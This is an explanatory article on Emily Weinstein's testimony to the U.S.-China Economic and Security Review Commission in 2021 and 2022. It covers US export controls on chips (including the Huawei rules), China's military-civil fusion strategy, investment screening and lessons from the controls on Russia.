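# Emily Weinstein's testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on technology controls

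## The Commission, the hearings and the controls in force

Emily Weinstein, a researcher on Chinese technology policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified twice to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The hearing on 19 March 2021 covered American investment in China, including in companies that serve the Chinese military. The hearing on 3 August 2022 dealt in part with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and what it meant for deterring China.

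Weinstein (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, called further attempts to reward or coerce China into changing a waste of time and effort, and urged the U.S. government to build up its own expertise instead, so that it could understand China better. Weinstein (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, discussed export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go to a given country, user or use. She argued that such controls work best when allies impose them together and for a clear purpose. Even then, she thought, nobody should expect them to affect China as they had affected Russia.

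Weinstein made four recommendations in 2021 and three in 2022. None of them names AI, but it comes up in her examples. In 2021 she mentioned Ziyan, a private Chinese firm that had exhibited armed swarming drones and claimed that they used AI to pick out and attack targets. In 2022 she mentioned iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that kept thriving after the United States had restricted it over abuses in Xinjiang. Her testimony bears on AI policy mainly through what she said about semiconductors.

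### What the Commission can do

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 October 2000, in that year's defence authorisation act. The statute, which the Commission reproduces as its charter, provides for twelve members on terms of about two years. The majority and minority leadership in each chamber each choose three members, which in effect splits the seats evenly between the parties. The Commission may hold hearings, administer oaths and request information from federal agencies, including the Pentagon and the CIA. It must send Congress a report by 1 December each year, with recommendations for Congress, the President or both.

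The Commission cannot write a regulation, refuse a licence or put a company on a list. A witness's recommendation has even less standing, since the commissioners may adopt it in their annual report, adapt it or ignore it, and Congress may then do the same with whatever they adopt. Still, both of Weinstein's appearances dealt with topics that the statute requires every annual report to discuss. One covered US investment in China, and the other covered the adequacy of US export control law.

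### The hearings and the witness

The first hearing was titled "U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex". Weinstein sat on Panel III with Jason Arterburn of C4ADS, a research group, and Nathan Picarsic of the consultancy Horizon Advisory. They discussed what China's markets for shares, debt and private investment meant for US national security. The first two panels covered Chinese capital markets and American investment in them, and the fourth covered US government restrictions.

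The second hearing, "Challenges from Chinese Policy in 2022: Zero-COVID, Ukraine, and Pacific Diplomacy", had a wider brief. Weinstein was on Panel II, "Russia's Invasion of Ukraine and Implications for Integrated Deterrence". The panel's other witnesses were Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, Edward Fishman of Columbia University and Sheena Chestnut Greitens of the University of Texas at Austin.

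Weinstein first testified to the Commission in March 2021, when she was a research analyst at CSET working on Chinese innovation and science policy, according to the Commission's biographical note, *Emily Weinstein* (2021). She had come from Pointe Bello, a strategic intelligence firm, and had contributed to an Australian project that tracks the defence links of Chinese universities. By August 2022 she was a research fellow, and the Commission's note for the second hearing lists her subjects as technology competition with China and US competitiveness in AI and machine learning.

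Weinstein later became a senior policy advisor at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items, according to the Commission's staff page, *Emily Weinstein*. The page lists her current post as director of the Commission's Technology and Innovation team.

### Controls on goods, on buyers and on money

BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and has authority only over items that are "subject to the EAR". US-origin items can be subject to the EAR anywhere in the world. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, that a foreign-made item can also be subject to the EAR if it contains more than a set percentage of controlled US content or is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. The second provision, called the foreign direct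 product rule, can apply even to an item with no American parts.

The seller of an item covered by the rules needs a licence only in some cases, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

Control by item is the oldest and simplest kind. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List on which every entry has a classification number, and exporters use that number and the destination to determine whether they must apply for a licence. Goods that are subject to the rules but not on the list are mostly low-technology consumer products. As Weinstein noted in 2022, they usually don't need a licence unless the buyer, the use or the country raises concern.

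End-user controls restrict exports according to who will finally receive and use the item abroad, and end-use controls according to what it will be used for. A government might want to keep laptops away from a missile institute, for example, without licensing every laptop sold abroad. Weinstein thought such controls were necessary where an item is widely available and most of its uses are harmless. They are difficult to apply because somebody has to find out who the buyer really is. The American definition of a "military end user" includes armed forces, national police and intelligence bodies, as well as any person or entity whose activities are intended to support military end uses. That last category is hard to police in China, where the national strategy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian and military technology, talent and money serve each other.

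The Entity List is the best-known control of this kind. It names foreign organisations to which nobody may send items subject to the EAR without a licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which organisations to list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming so. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can block a removal indefinitely.

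BIS attaches a review policy to each entry, so a listing is not quite a ban. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will refuse an application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine were harsher and used a "policy of denial", under which BIS would generally refuse.

Investment controls cover transactions that export controls don't. When an American fund buys shares in a Chinese drone maker, no goods leave the United States, and export rules don't cover the purchase. But the drone maker gets capital, and it may also get contacts and expertise if the investor takes an active part. Carolyn Bartholomew, then the Commission's chairman, drew this distinction when she opened the Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023). She described export controls as a way to keep adversaries from acquiring technologies,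 and investment screening as a way to stop "the flow of capital and transfer of know-how".

At the time of the 2021 hearing, the United States had an executive order targeting investment in the securities of companies it had designated as Chinese military companies. It did not start to establish outbound investment controls on whole technologies until another executive order in August 2023. Such controls ban or require notice of certain investments by US persons in foreign companies.

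### Huawei, step by step

In 2022, Weinstein used Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, as her main example of US chip controls on China. The case shows how the controls work together and how a gap in one rule led to the next rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List with effect from 16 May 2019 because American prosecutors had indicted the company on 13 counts, including knowingly causing US goods, technology and banking services to be supplied to Iran without a licence. These grounds had little to do with chips. BIS also listed 68 of Huawei's foreign affiliates, in 26 destinations from Belgium to Vietnam, because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the restriction. One of the 68 was HiSilicon, which designs Huawei's chips. BIS added 46 more affiliates in August 2019. From then on, anyone sending these companies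 an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial.

The weakness was in the phrase "subject to the EAR". HiSilicon designs chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. If the foundry is outside the United States, in Taiwan for example, the chip is a foreign product. The foreign direct product rule already existed, but it depended on the classification of the US technology, the classification of the finished item and the destination country, and it mainly covered items controlled for national security reasons. An ordinary phone processor could fall outside it. So Huawei could not freely buy American chips, but it could still have its own chips made abroad on American machines. The Commerce Department, in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, described this as undermining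 US export controls.

BIS closed the gap with a rule that took effect on 15 May 2020. The rule concerned companies marked with a special footnote on the Entity List, at first Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. It applied if production of the finished item depended on specified US technology or software and the seller knew the item was going to one of those companies. The item's classification and destination country no longer mattered.

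In an example BIS gave in the Federal Register, a foundry outside the United States makes a chip that Huawei designed. The foundry uses equipment that is essential to producing the chip and was built with specified US technology or software. Testing equipment counts as essential, and the equipment may itself be foreign-made. The finished chip is subject to the EAR even though it was made abroad and may contain no American parts, so the foundry needs a licence before shipping it to Huawei. A separate part of the rule covered chip designs that Huawei produced with specified US design software. Foundries had until 14 September 2020 to deliver chips whose production had begun before the rule took effect.

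The rule still left out chips that Huawei bought ready-made from other designers. In August 2020 the Commerce Department extended it to any foreign-made item based on US software or technology that would go into a part or device that a listed Huawei company made, bought or ordered. The extension also covered any deal in which one of those companies was a party, even as a middleman. The department listed 38 more affiliates, bringing the total to 152. Its stated aim was to treat foreign chips made with US technology like comparable American ones.

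In fifteen months, a restriction on what Americans could sell to one company became a restriction on what almost any advanced chip factory in the world could sell to it. The wider restriction works only because American technology is hard to avoid in chipmaking. Weinstein doubted that this would remain true if Washington used the foreign direct product rule too heavily. She told the Commission that broader use would probably work only for a short time and would then push companies to move production offshore, out of the rules' reach.

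### Why chips matter for AI

Training a large AI model consists mostly of repeating a few arithmetic operations on enormous tables of numbers. Ordinary processors do this slowly. Graphics processors and other specialised AI chips carry out thousands of the operations at once, and developers link thousands of these chips together. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes many chips. Each new generation of chips does more work with the same electricity, largely because manufacturers fit more and smaller transistors on the silicon and move data to them faster. A developer cut off from the newest chips can use older ones, but needs more of them, more power and more time. Chip controls therefore do more to make advanced AI slower and more expensive to develop than to prevent it.

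Chips are also easier to control than most of what goes into AI because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories, while research papers and software can be sent abroad in seconds.

Chipmaking equipment is even scarcer. A photolithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced type. Weinstein cited the general manager of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese firm in the same business, who told a state-run newspaper that his company could not replicate ASML's machines even with the blueprints. Controls on chips reduce a country's computing power the same year, while controls on equipment hinder its own chipmaking for years.

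None of this was yet a general policy towards China when Weinstein testified. The chip controls she described largely targeted named companies such as Huawei. In October 2022, two months after her second appearance, BIS issued controls on China's semiconductor industry. Nelson (2022) called them unprecedented in *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*, an interview with Weinstein.

Controls written for physical goods don't stop a Chinese company from renting time on a chip in a data centre abroad, because the chip never moves. Weinstein worked on this problem after the testimony. Her CSET alumni page, *Emily S. Weinstein*, lists work with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on how the government might cut off China's cloud-computing access to controlled chips.

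## March 2021: military-civil fusion and US investment in Chinese firms

The idea behind military-civil fusion is old. China's leaders have tried to make commercial industry serve the army since the People's Republic was founded in 1949. In her written statement for the March 2021 hearing, Weinstein argued that Xi Jinping had changed its standing by making it a national strategy in 2014–15, and that he wanted each new technology to strengthen the economy and the armed forces at the same time. She also thought the strategy was far from finished, citing an assessment from within the Chinese government that it was still at an early stage.

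### Technology in both directions

In one half of the strategy, called *mincanjun* or "spin-on", the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or a defence contractor adopts something developed by a private company or university. Chinese experts complained that this was slow. Private firms had to hold secrecy qualifications for three years before they could apply for other licences, and the military's slow purchasing deterred some of them. Even so, a state-owned Chinese think tank reported in 2019 that the number of private firms qualified for defence contracts had risen from about 500 in 2013 to more than 2,300. Weinstein thought this was an undercount, because only a small share of private firms need a specific licence to supply the military.

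Weinstein used drones as her case study. Ziyan, the private firm with armed drone swarms, is the example most relevant to AI, but the evidence is thin because the company was the only source for its claims about AI, and Weinstein did not say whether the PLA had bought any of the drones. She had a better example of demand from the military side in Lingkong Technologies, another drone maker, whose head said that defence companies had been approaching his firm about working together.

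The other half is *junzhuanmin*, or "spin-off", in which military technology moves into civilian industry. In 2017 China's defence patent office released 2,346 declassified patents for civilian use. The following year the industry ministry published a catalogue of 150 success stories, including a rescue vehicle for chemical accidents that a shipbuilder's subsidiary had developed. But many defence patents go unused, and one Chinese scholar calls these "sleeping beauties". Weinstein cited a 2019 Chinese analysis which found that only 15 percent of technologies from defence research reach the commercial market in China, compared with 50 to 60 percent in developed countries. She didn't explain how the analysts calculated these figures, so they are better evidence that Chinese experts were dissatisfied than of the gap's actual size.

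Commissioner Roy Kamphausen asked what was new about military-civil fusion. Weinstein pointed to spin-off, the transfer of military technology to civilian use. If some of that technology was now good enough to compete in civilian markets, she said, American policymakers should take it as a wake-up call about the PLA's progress. Her 15 percent figure fits poorly with that answer, because a system that wastes most of its research can still produce a few competitive products. Her written statement also described spin-off as barely under way.

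### Four channels

Weinstein described four ways in which the Chinese government tries to connect the two worlds.

Many leading Chinese universities own businesses through holding companies. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry, had ten wholly owned subsidiaries. The Commerce Department put one of them on the Entity List in August 2020 for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of PLA programmes. Tsinghua University's holding company controlled a group whose subsidiary made ships, satellite navigation systems and command-and-control equipment, and paid no value-added tax on designated military products. Weinstein warned against equating these holdings with American universities' investments in companies, because Chinese universities are far more beholden to their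 government.

Industry alliances bring companies, universities, ministries and military bodies together around a sector or a region. Weinstein listed China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance among them, though she gave no example of military work from it. The alliances she examined closely were regional. One in Shaanxi province included civilian universities and the PLA's Rocket Force Engineering University. Another, in Sichuan, was led by a state-owned company in Mianyang, the city that houses China's main nuclear weapons laboratory.

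China's finance ministry and defence industry regulator started a national military-civil fusion fund in 2018. Its shareholders include most of the big state-owned arms makers. Weinstein put its total scale at 150 billion yuan, about $21 billion, with 56 billion in the first phase. But a fund's announced size can be much larger than the amount it raises or invests. Her CSET colleague Zachary Arnold (2021) testified on an earlier panel about China's "guidance funds", which mix state and private money to support chosen industries. Officials had set up 1,741 of them with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion, and much of that sat in bank accounts because they could not find anything to invest in.

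The last channel is talent. A national defence scholarship supports 2,000 students a year, who must work in the defence industry for at least five years after graduating. Students who make "anti-Party or anti-socialist remarks" break their contract. Weinstein and a colleague had studied where graduates of 29 leading universities went in 2019. State-owned defence companies hired 6,000 of them directly, and three quarters of those came from the Seven Sons. This is some of the firmest evidence in her testimony because it counts people who took defence jobs, while much of the rest describes what institutions were set up to do.

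### What she recommended

All four of Weinstein's recommendations would help the US government, or American companies and universities, to know more about China. None would restrict anything.

Weinstein wanted an interagency working group on military-civil fusion that would meet regularly and produce a quarterly report with an unclassified summary for the public. She opposed a single government-wide definition of military-civil fusion, which some people in Washington had called for, because the strategy covers so much that any definition would be either too long to use or too vague to act on. A fixed definition would also "cripple" departments that have different jobs. An export licensing officer and a stock market regulator, for example, need to ask different questions about the same company. The working group would let them share facts without having to agree on a definition.

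Her second proposal was a public repository of Chinese-language material that companies and universities could use to check potential partners. CSET research had found that Chinese organisations were more likely to omit or obscure information in English than in Chinese. Many American institutions lack the time or language skills to notice, and Weinstein thought others preferred not to. Her example was Synopsys, an American chip-design firm which, according to China's education ministry, had held a training session on advanced semiconductor design at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The allegation matters for AI because a country needs design skill to make its own AI chips. Weinstein conceded that a repository would not stop a company that put money first, but it would prevent the company from claiming ignorance.

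During questioning, she added that Chinese web pages tend to disappear once the US government takes an interest in them, so the government must archive what it finds. She also said the government could direct the work while leaving much of it to think tanks or a public-private partnership.

She also asked for Chinese-language and regional expertise at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, and at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Both had depended on Chinese authorities to hand over what they needed for audits and investigations. Weinstein wanted both bodies to be able to check Chinese companies' claims themselves.

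The fourth recommendation came from the China Strategy Group, whose 2020 memo called for a US office to audit supply chains and set reporting rules for industry. Weinstein proposed staffing the office with Chinese speakers and having it forecast Chinese policy, especially on chokepoints, which are inputs a country must import because only a few foreign suppliers can make them. In 2022 she made a more developed proposal about chokepoints.

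Weinstein doubted that outside pressure could change China. She argued that Beijing had repeatedly made superficial changes to satisfy foreigners and then carried on as before. She also advised against trying to cripple China. She thought an administration had to choose its goal first, because a policy designed to damage China would look very different from one designed to make America more competitive. Commissioner Michael Wessel was impatient with the panel's modest ideas and said the country needed "giant strides" rather than baby steps.

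### Xiaomi and the military-company list

A week before the hearing, a federal judge ruled in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which gave the commissioners a test case. Congress had required the list in Section 1237 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, but the Pentagon published nothing for two decades. It named 20 companies in June 2020 and had 44 on the list by January 2021. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from trading in the listed companies' public securities. The Pentagon added Xiaomi, the phone maker, on 14 January 2021, and Xiaomi sued.

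On 12 March the court blocked the ban from applying to Xiaomi while the case continued. A law firm's summary, *D.C. District Court Blocks Xiaomi Designation as "Communist Chinese Military Company"* (2021), explains that the judge found too little evidence for the designation. In May both sides submitted the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Joint Proposed Order* (2021), which held that the designation had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that requires agencies to justify their decisions. The court vacated the designation on 25 May, according to Willkie's *OFAC publishes frequently asked question regarding Xiaomi Corporation* (2021), and Americans could buy the shares again.

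Weinstein and Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who had carried out the duties of the head of BIS in 2019, drew nearly opposite lessons from the injunction. Weinstein told the commissioners that the definition of a military company "might have been too broad", and that agencies needed their own, narrower definitions. Nikakhtar thought the definition too narrow and the standard of proof too high. Nikakhtar (2021), in *Testimony Before the United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, proposed lowering the Pentagon's standard to "reasonable cause to believe", as for the Entity List. She also argued that because Chinese law obliges every company to serve the state, Congress could let the Pentagon designate most Chinese firms in strategic sectors on the basis of those laws alone.

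Wessel similarly suggested that the United States should presume the worst about opaque Chinese companies and let them "earn" their way off its lists. Weinstein agreed that Washington should stop relying on Beijing to be transparent, but she again recommended more expertise at the SEC.

The Xiaomi case supports her argument about expertise better than her argument about definitions. Xiaomi won because the Pentagon had not gathered enough evidence, and better researchers might have found more or advised against the listing. A footnote in her testimony wrongly attributes Section 1237, a 1999 provision, to the defence act for fiscal year 2021. That act contains Section 1260H, which introduced the category of "military-civil fusion contributor". The Pentagon had designated Xiaomi under Section 1237, so Xiaomi's win provides little evidence about whether the newer definition was too broad.

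Section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish a list, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, whereas Section 1237 authorised the President to use emergency economic powers and became a foundation for the Treasury's investment sanctions. Being on the Pentagon's list therefore does not automatically bar investors from buying a company's shares. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to the January 2025 list and removed 10, according to WilmerHale (2026), in *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*. Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers, rejected the label of Chinese military company, and Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, reported fears that tougher restrictions would follow.

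### Delisting and the audit files

In October 2020, 217 Chinese companies were listed on the main American exchanges, with a combined market value of $2.2 trillion. The Chinese authorities would not let the accounting board inspect their auditors' work in China. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if the board cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Nikakhtar welcomed the act because investors could not rely on accounts that nobody had been able to check.

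Weinstein called it a promising first step but warned that the United States would lose information about companies that stopped being listed in New York. Companies listed there have to publish filings, which analysts like her used to trace who owned what. She had struggled for years to get comparable documents from the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, and she expected Hong Kong to become more difficult too. She accepted that there was a case for delisting companies in which the Chinese government or military was closely involved.

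The threat eventually worked. The accounting board reached an agreement with the Chinese authorities in August 2022 and announced in December that it had obtained complete access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for the first time. This kept the companies' filings available, as Weinstein had wanted, but it also counts against her view that pressure on Beijing produces only cosmetic change, at least where the demand is specific and Chinese companies have a lot to lose.

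### Which investments to restrict

Several commissioners were considering a new body to screen American investment in China, and they wanted the witnesses' advice on what it should look for. Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland began by asking how much was at stake, since the American holdings she had seen that day looked small. Nathan Picarsic of Horizon Advisory answered that the harm was greater than the sums suggested. He said American money lowers a Chinese company's cost of capital, gives it legitimacy abroad and is no longer available to an American competitor. Weinstein suggested sorting the risks into "buckets", such as health data, proprietary or defence technology, and threats to democracy.

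Cleveland was not satisfied. "I think we've broadened the problem rather than narrowed it in some ways," she said, adding that, having worked in government, she would not want to give officials such a loose mandate.

Commissioner Derek Scissors said that Congress was already thinking in terms of sectors, so the witnesses should either name the sectors or explain why the approach was wrong. Weinstein said she would start with whatever China deemed essential in its new five-year plan, but she did not have the plan in front of her and named no sectors from it. Jason Arterburn of C4ADS listed sectors including AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, batteries, biotechnology, energy, rare earths and agriculture. He had chosen them by asking where each country was vulnerable and how bad the consequences would be.

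Scissors noted that everyone had started from what China was doing. He said the United States was richer and more advanced, and could perhaps start from its own goals. Cleveland later raised the same objection with Weinstein, asking whether following Chinese plans would leave America always catching up.

Weinstein agreed that it would, if that were all the United States did. She proposed that the government use Chinese plans to decide which American sectors needed protection from technology transfer, while separately assessing where the United States was strong and wanted to improve. She did not want an American copy of Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan. Arterburn added that Chinese companies also wait for the plans before they move, so the US government might not be far behind if it read them promptly.

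Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler closed the panel by raising a problem that neither answer had addressed. The Pentagon restricts companies because of what it knows about China's military modernisation, which China is unlikely to publish. A five-year plan can show that Beijing cares about AI, but not which AI company is working on a missile.

### How much American money matters

Arnold had already given the Commission reasons to doubt that investment restrictions would slow Chinese AI at all. He did not think a shortage of capital, particularly American capital, was holding back China's technology industry. Chinese AI companies raised over $12 billion in disclosed private funding in 2018, more than the total foreign direct investment in China's IT sector that year. Investments by large American companies in Chinese start-ups fell from 75 in 2018 to 43 in 2020.

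He also looked up the largest foreign shareholder in five well-known technology companies on mainland exchanges. The American fund manager Vanguard was the largest at iFlytek, the speech-recognition firm, with 0.22 percent of the shares, and at SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, with 0.84 percent. If Americans had to sell, other investors would buy their shares, and if they didn't, the Chinese government probably would.

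Nikakhtar described far more American investment than Arnold did, putting American holdings at $221 billion in Chinese and Hong Kong AI companies and $21 billion in semiconductor companies. The difference is partly because Arnold's five companies trade on the mainland, while the giants with large foreign ownership, such as Alibaba and Tencent, trade in New York or Hong Kong. His data also date from March 2021, when the Trump order already barred Americans from buying shares in three of the five. The bigger problem is that her totals measure the market value of holdings, which is a poor guide to how much investors have contributed to Chinese AI. When an American buys existing shares, the money goes to the seller, not the company. Picarsic's point about the cost of capital still holds, though he admitted that the effect was hard to quantify.

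The one good reason Arnold saw to watch investment was that venture investors often bring technical advice, customers and contacts, which can be harder to replace than cash. No office in or out of government could identify which deals included such help, so he wanted better information first, then narrow restrictions that allies would join. He thought fixing immigration law to attract foreign scientists would do more for national security than restricting investment.

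Arnold and Nikakhtar both started from the fact that Chinese law requires every company to cooperate with the state. Nikakhtar took this as grounds for designating most strategic firms. Arnold concluded that a tie to the state could not distinguish a dangerous company from a harmless one, and that a ban based on such ties would block many ordinary investments. His argument is stronger if the aim is to slow a particular technology. If the aim is simply to keep American savings away from the PLA, it matters much less whether the company can find the money elsewhere. Arnold also considered withholding American savings reasonable in the case of companies that abuse human rights.

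The Commission's annual report in November 2021 recommended that Congress create an authority to screen the movement of critical supply chains and production to China, including related American investment. The recommendation addressed a supply chain concern similar to Weinstein's, but it called for a government power to intervene, whereas she had asked for audits and reporting.

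## August 2022: lessons for China from the export controls on Russia

When Weinstein returned to the Commission on 3 August 2022, the United States and its allies had spent five months trying to cut Russia off from advanced technology. The commissioners wanted to know whether the same approach would work on China. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had just visited Taiwan, and China had responded with live-fire exercises and bans on Taiwanese goods.

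Weinstein took the controls on Russia as evidence that export controls work best with a clear purpose and allied support. But China makes far more of its own technology than Russia does, and many more of the world's supply chains run through it. Even well-aimed controls with allied support would therefore delay China rather than cripple it. U.S. controls without allied support would do less, because China could buy from other countries.

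### What the controls did to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, BIS restricted exports to Russia and Belarus in four ways. It required licences for a wide range of technology, including fairly basic items with possible military uses, and generally refused to grant those licences. Ordinary consumer goods could still be exported. A new foreign direct product rule applied the same restrictions to foreign goods made with American technology, as the Huawei rule had done for one company. BIS also added more than 100 organisations to the Entity List, after which they could receive only food and medicine. Military buyers needed a licence even for low-technology goods.

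Weinstein counted 38 countries, including Taiwan, in the group that coordinated controls. They had a practical reason to join, because Washington exempted participating countries' exports from most of its rules on foreign-made goods.

Weinstein cited Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, who reported that US exports to Russia in the newly controlled categories were 95.9 percent lower by value between 24 February and 1 July than in the same period of 2021. This shows that American companies obeyed the rules, but it shows little about what Russia could get elsewhere. On other countries' exports, she cited Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who found that exports to Russia from countries that had imposed no sanctions had also fallen sharply.

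Export controls may not have caused most of that wider fall. Edward Fishman, who had worked on Russia sanctions in government, told the same panel that sales to Russia from countries such as China and India had collapsed because it is hard to pay for things without American banks. Weinstein credited the controls "in conjunction with financial sanctions", and her evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

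She also cited a Russian government document from April that said GDP could fall by as much as 12.4 percent in 2022. Russia's statistics agency first put the actual fall at 2.1 percent and later revised it down. GDP is a poor test of controls meant to deprive an army of components, since high oil prices and military spending can hold it up while factories run short of parts. But the forecast was one of Weinstein's main reasons for speaking of "success" in isolating the Russian economy.

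The shortage of parts eased too. In August, Weinstein thought that Beijing was mostly being careful to follow the US controls, although in June BIS had added five Chinese firms to the Entity List for supplying Russian companies already on it. Three months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2022 Report to Congress* described China as still avoiding open violations of sanctions but selling Russia more "desperately needed semiconductors". Over the following years, Russian buyers obtained Western chips through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and Russia kept using them to build missiles and drones.

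The Russian case shows that allied controls can do a lot of damage quickly, but that some of the effect wears off as middlemen adapt. This supports Weinstein's advice to expect less from controls on China. It also means a coalition has to keep enforcing its controls for years after announcing them.

### Why China would be harder

China's leaders were trying to reduce their dependence on foreign technology well before U.S. restrictions on Huawei gave them a strong reason to in 2019. A national plan for 2006–2020 was already meant to remedy weak domestic innovation. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and in 2015 Made in China 2025 called for domestic substitutes in fields from industrial robots to mobile phone chips.

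Weinstein argued that those restrictions made Beijing try harder to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. She cited a 2021 study by Paul Triolo, who found that the government was ordering Chinese companies to phase out American chips and other vital components. The order did not cover Japanese, South Korean, European or Taiwanese suppliers, so China was moving away from American suppliers before it could do without foreign ones altogether. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had started developing their own chips, and Baidu said in August 2021 that its second-generation AI chip had entered mass production. China was also set to build 31 major chip factories by 2024. Many would make older types of chip, which US controls mostly did not restrict.

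These are stronger evidence that China is trying than that it is succeeding. An internet company that designs an AI chip still needs a foundry to make it. Fishman told the commissioners that only about 20 percent of the chips in Chinese products were made in China, against a target of 70 percent by 2025. He added that China had put $70 billion into its C919 airliner but still had to buy the engines from a Western supplier.

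The best evidence of what China lacked came from Chinese state media. In 2018 the newspaper *S&T Daily* ran 35 articles on technologies that China had to import, from photolithography machines to aviation-grade steel. Each article named the leading foreign suppliers and any Chinese firm working on a substitute, and discussed why catching up would be hard. Ben Murphy of CSET analysed the series in a report published in May 2022. Some gaps existed because foreign suppliers had decades of accumulated experience. One Chinese expert gave operating systems as an example, because Windows, Android and iOS had taken years of trial and error.

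The list shows that China had weaknesses in 2018 and could not fix some of them quickly, which suggests that controls could hurt it. But many of the leading suppliers were in Europe, Japan and South Korea, so Weinstein concluded that Washington could not exploit the weaknesses alone.

China could also retaliate. Weinstein pointed to its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Beijing punish foreigners who carry out another country's sanctions against China. Her testimony dates the law to January 2021, but China's legislature passed it that June. In January, the commerce ministry issued separate rules against the extraterritorial use of foreign laws, which she also mentions. Beijing had not yet made full use of either the law or the rules.

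Chinese chipmaking came up again in questioning because of news in July that the foundry SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, a more advanced generation than many people had expected. Weinstein said she had found no example showing that SMIC had done this with American technology, equipment or staff. She inferred that it had relied on other countries or on its own abilities, and offered this as proof that controls could not stop Chinese innovation. The inference is weak, because American tools were hard to avoid in any advanced chip factory and SMIC had been buying them for years. If SMIC used them for the new chips, its progress would show that the controls had gaps.

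Fishman and Weinstein did agree on a goal. He wanted to keep China at least one generation of technology behind, and ideally several. She said the aim was "to keep China generations behind us" without trying to destroy companies or a whole industry. In 2021 she had told the commissioners that an administration had to choose its goal before its policy, but she had not offered a goal as definite as this one.

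### The satellite precedent

Weinstein's main example of a unilateral control that backfired was the control on commercial satellites. In 1999 the US government, worried that technology transfers were helping China's missile programme, moved satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's munitions list. European manufacturers responded by building satellites with no American parts. Buyers called these "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations that govern the munitions list, and China could buy them without American permission.

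China became a leading space power despite US export controls. The US share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, and BIS later estimated that export controls had cost the industry between $988 million and $2 billion in foreign sales from 2009 to 2012.

The fall in market share is not conclusive evidence of the rule's effect. The baseline is four years older than the rule, and Weinstein gave no figure for 1998, so some of the decline may have come before the rule. The share may also have fallen because the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, the satellite-phone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, and European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors. Commercial satellites sell in small numbers, so a few big orders can change a country's share substantially. The BIS estimate is better evidence because it is an attempt to isolate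 the sales lost to export controls, and the ITAR-free satellites show how customers avoided the rule.

Her evidence on China has different weaknesses. She attributed the finding about China's rise in space to a 2020 report "from this Commission", but her footnote cites a Project 2049 Institute study that she wrote with three co-authors. China's rise also does not show that the controls failed to slow it.

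The Russian case is a good guide to technologies that several countries can already supply, but less so to the scarcest chipmaking equipment, because no European or Asian rival was ready to replace ASML. ASML is Dutch, though, so the United States still needed an ally's help or a rule that applied in an ally's territory.

### A fifth export control regime

Weinstein's first recommendation was to turn the Russia coalition into a permanent body. She and Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, had set out the idea in May in *COCOM's daughter?*, an article in the trade journal *WorldECR* (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022). COCOM was the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

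Four multilateral export control regimes existed in 2022:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles.
- The Australia Group covers items used in chemical and biological weapons.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods.

Russia belonged to all of these regimes except the Australia Group, and it was chairing the missile regime in the year it invaded Ukraine. The regimes decide by consensus, so the other members could not change a control list or expel Russia unless Russia agreed. China belonged to the nuclear group, and Weinstein expected China to become disruptive there if tensions grew.

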